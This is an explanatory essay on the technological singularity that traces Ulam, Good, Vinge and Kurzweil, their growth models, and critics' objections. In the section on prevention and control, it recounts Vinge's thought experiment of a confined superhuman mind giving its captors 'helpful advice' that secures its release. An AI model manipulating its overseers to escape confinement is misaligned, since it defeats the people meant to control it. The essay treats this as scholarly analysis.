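# The technological singularity as a forecast: Vinge, Kurzweil and the use of the idea in strategic planning

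## What "singularity" means in technology forecasting

The technological singularity is the forecast that machines more intelligent than people will bring change too fast or too strange to predict with present methods. Its two best-known advocates, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, use the term somewhat differently. Vinge means the point after which people cannot reliably foresee events, because minds greater than their own will be shaping them. Kurzweil expects computing power to climb steeply but regularly, and he puts dates on that climb. In an older version of the idea, the British statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion".

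### The word

Mathematicians call a point singular when a function stops behaving normally there. A simple case is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. If the horizontal axis is time, the graph's vertical asymptote is a date that the curve climbs towards but never reaches. Physicists' equations also contain such points, for example at the centre of a black hole. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that physicists often take them as a sign that the model must break down and that something missing from it must take over. An equation that goes to infinity on a given date may therefore be better evidence of the equation's limits than of what will happen on that date.

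The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word to the history of technology in his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about how accelerating technological progress and changes in how people live seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention machines or intelligence.

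"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, for something worse than the blow-up of 1/x: close to such a point a function of complex numbers swings so wildly that it comes near every possible value. Ulam may have meant nothing so exact. But on the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the extension of a function beyond the region where it is first known, and no such extension can run through a singular point. (By Ulam's account von Neumann foresaw much of the Second World War correctly, and then wrongly expected another calamity almost at once.)

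According to the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), Vinge introduced the term in its present sense in a 1983 opinion article, and Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book spread it. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the term. The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which Chalmers prefers, refers to Good's intelligence explosion. The strict sense refers to a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity.

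Current usage is no more precise. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In December Altman said the world was "on the eve of the singularity" and wanted limits on how far AI may outstrip people, so that people could still "make good predictions about the future" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). ABC's definition is close to Good's idea, while Altman's concern in December is close to Vinge's. Sanders also points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no observation could decide between Altman's two statements.

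### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes only a few lines. With the step that Chalmers fills in, it runs as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any person.
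3. It can therefore design a machine better than the best that people can design. People designed the first machine, so the new one can be better than the first.
4. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on down the line.
5. Human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage.

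Good's account of how engineers could reach step 1 responds to a 1962 television remark by the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but argued that if engineers could build one, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". An earlier version, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), treats building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard as the main problem. Good estimated there that a machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. Neither paper gives a calculation for these figures, although they are Good's whole case that the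 distance from ordinary to extraordinary intelligence is short.

The 1962 paper also defines "explosive" more exactly. Good uses the word there to mean far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, which is a large claim but does not imply infinite speed. He even allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

Steps 1 to 5 leave open how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and whether repeated improvement becomes an explosion depends on both. If successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each is better than the last, but none reaches 2.

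### Three curves

A quantity grows exponentially when each doubling takes the same amount of time. If it doubles every two years, it is four times as large after four years and 32 times as large after ten. Its value is finite on every date, however steep the curve looks.

If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic. When the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … comes to four. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the formula reaches infinity at year four. If the quantity starts at 1, its value after t years is 4/(4 − t), which is the 1/x curve again with its singular point moved to year four.

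An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as growth approaches a limit, such as when a pond fills up or a market runs out of buyers. The table shows all three curves from the same starting point, with a ceiling of 100 for the S-curve.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
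| 4 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

After two years the three curves are almost impossible to tell apart, and the exponential and the S-curve stay close for some years more. Much of the dispute over the singularity is about which curve people are looking at when they can see only its early part.

One equation covers the first two cases. Let A be the quantity and k a constant:

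$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The growth exponent p sets how strongly the present level feeds back into the rate of growth. Growth is exponential at p = 1 and hyperbolic above 1, where each doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the last. In the halving example, p = 2, so a first doubling of two years leads to infinity after four years. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, and the same first doubling leads to infinity after about 30 years. To get an S-curve, Ord starts from the exponential case and subtracts a term, $kA^2/K$, which is negligible while A is small and stops growth when A reaches the ceiling K.

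Chalmers traces the reasoning behind the four-year sum to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves AI programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they do two years' work in one calendar year, and after the second they do it in six months. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. As Chalmers says, physics rules out the literal infinity, and Ord doubts that any of the researchers working on such models believe in it. These researchers claim that the hyperbola might fit well over a long period before something stops it.

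In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the curve's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each is roughly half the time then left before the singular date, as in the example above.

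The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster's formula gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. World population has since passed 8 billion, up from about 3 billion when the paper appeared, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s. People chose to have fewer children, a possibility the equation left out. A hyperbola can therefore fit two thousand years of data, and three more decades after that, without showing what will end the trend. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as suggesting that social, biological or ecological limits would take effect first.

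### Three readings of the singularity

By 2007 Yudkowsky was complaining that people mixed separate ideas about the singularity into "Singularity paste". A post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) sorts these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean **accelerating change**. Technology helps to build more technology, so change speeds up, and people who judge the future by their own recent past will expect too little change. The strong version of this view is that progress also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive.

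Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a **limit of prediction**, which Yudkowsky calls the "event horizon". Human brains have produced all technology so far, and on this view, once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind, not just in its technology. The strong form of the view holds that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

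**The intelligence explosion** is Good's interpretation, which Yudkowsky shares. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements will multiply like a nuclear chain reaction and produce superintelligence before they reach physical limits.

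The three meanings of "singularity" are not interchangeable. A forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099 must assume that prediction still works and that the old pace still holds. The first assumption contradicts the strong claim about the limit of prediction, and the second contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion. The core claims of all three are compatible.

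Yudkowsky also rejected a definition from the Extropians, a techno-optimist movement, who had placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. That is the midpoint of an S-curve, a little after year 13 in the table's example. He objected that this definition has no premises or conclusions to argue about. Which reading deserves the name remains unsettled. Yudkowsky says that Vinge's is the original, while Chalmers takes Good's as the core.

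### AGI, superintelligence, forecasts and scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Companies and governments define it differently, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster states which definition they are using. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual activity. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and he adds a separate, earlier stage for machines that are more intelligent than any human but fall short of that threshold. This middle stage is useful because Good's argument depends on a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which could arrive well before superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. Using any of these terms assumes that intelligence can be compared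 across very different systems. Chalmers grants that assumption for the sake of argument and admits that others may not.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen and how likely it is. Good made one when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. The 1962 paper had given 1978 as a guess. A scenario describes a possible future that people use to test their plans, and it can be useful even if its author thinks it unlikely. A military staff may rehearse the loss of a port without expecting to lose it. Forecasts and scenarios are easy to confuse when a calculation depends on a condition. Von Foerster calculated that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". With the condition, this is a scenario. Newspapers drop the condition,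 which turns it into a forecast with a date.

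## Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence as the limit of prediction

Vinge reached the idea through a problem in writing fiction. Early in his career he sent the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. Campbell rejected it, writing, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is cleverer than any human, but has to invent the character's thoughts with only a human mind.

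On a scientific panel in 1982, Vinge applied the same difficulty to the real future. As he recalled in a 2001 interview (excerpted in *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction), he said that if anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence, things would very soon be different, and the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on that panel, and then wrote a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The column calls the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black ...". It already troubled science-fiction writers, he wrote, since anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

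The column appeared in January 1983. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, by the blogger Socrates (2012), reproduces the page from that issue, and Vinge gives the same date in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the column to January 1993, which makes it look like a companion piece to the paper Vinge gave that year.

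Vinge published *Marooned in Realtime*, a sequel to his novel *The Peace War*, in 1986. Both earned Hugo nominations, according to Blaschke, who interviewed him. The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* were in suspended time when the rest of humanity vanished, and they argue about whether everyone else died or turned into something greater. Vinge never shows the superhumans, which is one way to avoid Campbell's objection.

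Vinge made the best-known statement of this idea in March 1993, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Cleveland on the science and technology needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years (*Vision 21*, 1993). He predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He cited von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

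### The argument of 1993

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence, and he took their number as a further reason for confidence that one of them would succeed:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
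- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, so the four are less independent than they appear. Vinge based his thirty-year claim mainly on the remarkably steady improvement in hardware over the previous few decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not assign a probability to that range.

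Estimates of how far the hardware had to go differed. Vinge reports a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and the second in about 66, around 2058.

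Vinge also expected the software to be hard to develop, with many false starts. He thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. By that reasoning, hardware parity marks the earliest plausible date for such machines. If parity comes late in Moravec's range, hardly any time is left to develop the software before the window closes in 2030.

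Vinge relied on an analogy to describe what happens next. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they run "what if" simulations in their heads, while natural selection tests designs in the world, one generation at a time. Machines that run such simulations faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals, and they could work on creating more intelligent machines on a still shorter time scale. This is close to Good's argument, but it adds a reason to expect rapid change. It gives no rate, though, and Vinge admitted that for the month or two (or day or two) after the event he had "only analogies to point to".

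### Why prevention and control looked weak

Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else makes it first.

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines in physical confinement or under strict rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against confinement with a thought experiment. He imagined a person locked in a house with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner gets a year of thought for every 32 seconds that pass outside. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen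 to bring about release.

This prisoner is only a human who thinks faster. Vinge called that "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively better mind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. Vinge thought most people who speculated about superintelligence mistakenly imagined only the faster kind.

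Vinge objects to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted machine. Both this argument and the one against bans depend on rivals being unable to hold each other back. Both would weaken if states or companies could verify one another's restraint, but the argument about the prisoner would not.

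Five years later, Vinge described a possible arms race between two states, each running a military programme to build a superhuman intellect and convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both sides take very large risks. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

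In 1993 Vinge still saw some room for influence. He argued that people would start the process and could set its initial conditions, and that small actions could have large effects, although it might be unclear which actions were right. He suggested pursuing the second and third routes through networks, interfaces and teams of people and computers, which he called **intelligence amplification**. He recommended allowing such teams in chess tournaments and using the Internet as a joint human and machine tool. He thought intelligence amplification would be a much easier route than AI because the hardest development problems were already solved in humans.

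Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, since it lets people take part in the transition. But in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of the paper, he regretfully concluded that it might not be. Amplified individuals, he wrote, would form "a rather sinister elite", with millions of years of evolution inclining them to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be more benign. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

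### What failure would look like

Vinge described what he would expect to see if he were wrong. If the sceptics about machine minds were right, or if neurons were far more powerful than most people thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but progress would end, as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

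Vinge did predict signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work until true technological unemployment appeared, and even radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster.

In 1998 Vinge moved his main doubt from hardware to software. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously been impossible, and gave them a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a thousandfold improvement would add only about ten times that amount. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his wording a bungle because it gives no measure of effectiveness.

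The rule did lead Vinge to a sign people could watch for. If programmers kept building the largest systems by deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on failure. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, and the most powerful systems were best described in animal terms, he thought a singularity was likely on its way. Developers today train large AI systems on data and then run experiments to find out what the systems can do, which is much closer to the second description.

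### Arrival and unpredictability

Vinge's idea of the singularity combines two separate claims, that superhuman minds will arrive and that people cannot foresee what follows. Someone could accept the first and still expect to predict a good deal about those minds, or could accept the second and think the unimaginable world is a million years away.

Vinge's early wording of the second claim was absolute. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He based this on the gap between people and other animals, and on guesses about strongly superhuman minds. Such minds might communicate at bandwidths far above speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. Vinge thought even good and evil, as people understand them, assume separate and fairly stable selves.

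For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on these ideas. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. He began by reducing the concept to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In earlier conversations, most critics had doubted that anyone could build even a human-level machine, but to Vinge's surprise, this group mostly disputed the claim of unknowability.

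Hanson's own comment criticized Vinge's comparison of people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, not because they are some number of levels less intelligent. People have general language and a growing science of minds, and groups already manage systems that no single member understands. He expected superhuman intelligence to make the future somewhat harder to predict, but not impossible. He also complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block, which let clever people stop thinking where thought was most useful.

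Other participants offered predictions that they expected to survive the arrival of superhuman minds:

- **Physics.** The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can rule things out without knowing what later technology will look like. Faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and they derived this from principles known since the 1920s.
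- **Economics.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected competing superhuman agents to be partly predictable from economic rationality. Max More, another philosopher, pointed out that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and so predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".
- **Selection.** The programmer Hal Finney observed that a butterfly has a crude model of people, as large animals to avoid, and that the model works. Principles of selection and evolution might likewise give people a few simple and correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own.

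Bostrom added that the people who build a superintelligence could influence its values, and that those values would then shape the world, so anyone who knew the builders' aims would know something about the outcome. He noted that this holds only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and that someone who knew the values might still be unable to work out what they imply. His sharpest point was that if nothing about the later world can be known, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good version of it, and Vinge's own advice about setting the initial conditions loses its purpose.

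Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that no intelligence could reach. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he would defend "this mild form": once superhumans exist, progress will differ in kind from anything earlier, and people will be able to know less about it. Over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's but an enormously better unconscious. From outside, it would resemble a human being with extraordinary intuition. He replied to Hanson's complaint about the mental block that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

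The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had remarked that a "resistive term" always makes a singularity finite, and that superhumans would still depend on everybody else for necessities. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and had never meant otherwise, but he expected superhumans to have their own infrastructure before long.

The critics had the stronger argument over "unknowable", and Vinge more or less admitted it. Still, a substantial part of his claim holds. Physics rules out some futures but leaves open an immense number, which differ in almost everything people care about, such as who holds power or whether humans survive. Bostrom's example of a safe prediction was that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Even if that is right, people on Earth could not use it to predict what would happen to them.

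In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied on this point and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might be unimaginable after a billion years of improvement, but that Vinge thought the same change would take only a few years. Hanson read the argument about simulations as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers became vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. His own study of growth since 10,000 BC, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), allowed for a switch to much faster growth, but in about another century and a half.

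Finney replied to the second problem that in 1998 all the world's computers together might still have been too weak, compared with all its brains, to show up in the figures. That is possible, but it would explain why evidence is missing without providing any. Vinge did not defend his timing in detail, and Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That conclusion is fair on the speed of the changes but otherwise a little harsh, since Vinge had at least given reasons for expecting them to be hard to understand.

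### Planning for a world without a singularity

During the same discussion Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very fast takeoff first. His second possibility was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never get beyond software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. In February 2007 he devoted a talk to this second case at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

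In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe. He wrote that events beyond it were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But if the singularity does not happen, plans that reach beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal, so anyone who prepares only for the singularity will have neglected the futures in which preparation helps.

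The talk begins with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects that try to exploit better hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop demanding faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is. Vinge then described three ways the following tens of thousands of years might go, drawing each as a path on a graph of technology against population, with no time axis.

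In **A Return to MADness**, nuclear powers go back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), under which each side deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. Environmental stress would make another such standoff more dangerous.

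**The Golden Age** is the hopeful scenario. Population declines peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and over a very long time population and power both grow again. Vinge wanted research into extending human life for this future, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal interest in what happens then.

Vinge found The Wheel of Time much more plausible than The Golden Age. In that scenario, huge disasters eventually strike despite the best planning, and civilisation repeatedly falls or staggers, then recovers. Nobody knows how deep such cycles would go or how long they would last, "except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth".

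None of the three scenarios is a forecast. Two years earlier, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) had recommended scenarios as a way to stay flexible, which he preferred to "betting the farm on one vision of the future". In this method, planners work out the symptoms of each scenario, watch for them, take the opportunities that come and perhaps prevent the worst. Vinge admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise.

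In 2007 Vinge added a second limit. Good judgement about risk also needs experience, and humanity has only one history to learn from. Nobody can compare a hundred civilisations to find out how dangerous nuclear deterrence is, or whether a full recovery from collapse is possible. He therefore ended by calling for self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would improve the odds of survival and, over centuries, provide other histories to compare. These would first require cheaper launches. Reaching orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, and he urged people to reject any major programme for humans in space that did not first aim to cut this at least tenfold. He added that settlements would probably matter in a singularity too, though they would then be "embedded in inconceivabilities".

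## Kurzweil: exponential computing and a merger with machines by 2045

Kurzweil took up forecasting to help him time his inventions. As he recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he came to think in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time. He began to model how fast computers, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products around the components that would be available at launch. Unlike Vinge, who had encountered the singularity as something he could not write about, Kurzweil arrived at it by extending these projections further into the future.

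In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil called the pattern behind his charts the "law of accelerating returns." The book already included one of his two famous dates, 2029, by which he predicted machines would routinely pass the Turing test. In that test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

### Tools that build better tools

The law rests on two feedback loops, which Kurzweil describes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In the first, each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil contributed to Edge's *What's Your Law?*, they were using workstations that worked out many details of the next generation's design. In the second, people spend more on computing as it becomes cheaper, and part of the extra spending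 pays for further improvement. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially for ever, because each follows an S-curve, but he argues that a chain of S-curves can add up to exponential growth. His fullest account of how one technology replaces another is in *Celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), an anniversary collection of essays. When a technology matures and its gains shrink, research money moves to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors were established in portable radios and ready to replace tubes in computers.

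Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow. The four past transitions are fair evidence that successors tend to appear, but they do not explain why the next one must be ready on time. Critics of the curves begin with this objection.

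Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and in 2005 he divided the whole history into six epochs. Each uses the information-processing methods of the one before it to create something new:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology.** DNA stores the designs of living things.
3. **Brains.** Animals store and process information in patterns of nerve cells.
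4. **Technology.** People build machines that store and process information too.
5. **Merger.** Human intelligence and technology combine, and the singularity begins.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computing.

Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure is right if each decade is counted entirely at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800.

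Either total requires a way to measure a "year of progress", and the evidence for this is much weaker than for computing. Kurzweil plots the gaps between milestones taken from fifteen lists by different compilers, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. Complex cells took two billion of the roughly four billion years of life's history to appear. The World Wide Web followed the personal computer by 14 years, out of the 30 or so between the personal computer and Kurzweil's writing. When each gap is about the same fraction of the time from its start to the present, the pattern is hyperbolic, with its singular point at the present. These charts therefore do not support the plain exponential that he reads from them.

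### The equations of 2001

The 2001 essay contains a small model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

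$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C_1 C_2 W$$

This is the growth equation $dA/dt = kA^p$ with p = 1. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

The exponential follows from the assumption that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit design and a better way of wiring chips, for example, each improve the computer by some factor. If power rose faster than knowledge, p would be above 1 and growth would be hyperbolic. If each addition to knowledge improved computers less than the one before, p would be below 1 and every doubling would take longer than the last. Because the model assumes that p equals 1, it cannot be used to determine which of these cases is correct.

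Kurzweil then compared the model with 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, but his data curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To explain the bend he brought in the second feedback loop, as a quantity N for spending on computing, which grows exponentially at its own rate g:

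$$N = N_0 e^{gt}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 N V$$

The solution, writing a for $C_1 C_2 N_0$, is

$$W(t) = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{a}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)\right]$$

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's printed solution instead simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The error matters little, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential and the curve he fits to the data is one.

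Kurzweil acknowledges that a double exponential is still finite on every date. By the singularity, he means the period when the curve looks nearly vertical to people living through it. Whether the curve stays finite depends on how he treats N. In words, he explains higher spending as a response to cheaper computing, but in his equations spending follows a fixed schedule regardless of V. With a small change that made N rise in proportion to V, p would be 2 and the formula would reach infinity on a definite date, which Kurzweil says is not the kind of singularity he means.

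### The year the lines cross

To get dates, Kurzweil compares the computing power that $1,000 buys with an estimate for the human brain. If C is the number of calculations per second for $1,000 in year Y, his fitted curve is

$$\log_{10} C = 6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100} - 11$$

The doubling time on this curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The logarithm of this number is 16.3, so the curve reaches it when $3.4^{(Y-1900)/100}$ equals 27.3/6, or 4.55, late in 2023. Kurzweil gives the date as around 2023. The same method gives his other three dates. One cent buys a brain's worth of computing around 2037, $1,000 buys the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049,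 and one cent buys the same amount around 2059.

From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil bases these figures on the simple calculations that a neural network needs, which he says cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones. He estimates that a factor of 100 shifts the dates by about six years, so without this lower cost the first crossing would come around 2029.

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so the estimate could be badly wrong. A connection might do more than one calculation each time it passes a signal, or much of the activity might be irrelevant to thought. Kurzweil replies that even errors of several orders of magnitude move the date by relatively few years. That holds if computing keeps growing at the speed he expects. If matching a brain takes 1,000 times more computing than he thought, computers need about ten more doublings. The table shows the delay for errors of different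 sizes.

| Doubling time | Brain needs 10 times more | 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve (11 months in 2023, then falling) | 3 years | 8.5 years | 16 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 16 months | 4.4 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years | 40 years |

On his own curve, then, a thousandfold underestimate moves the crossing from 2023 to 2032. A thousandfold overestimate would have put it in 2014.

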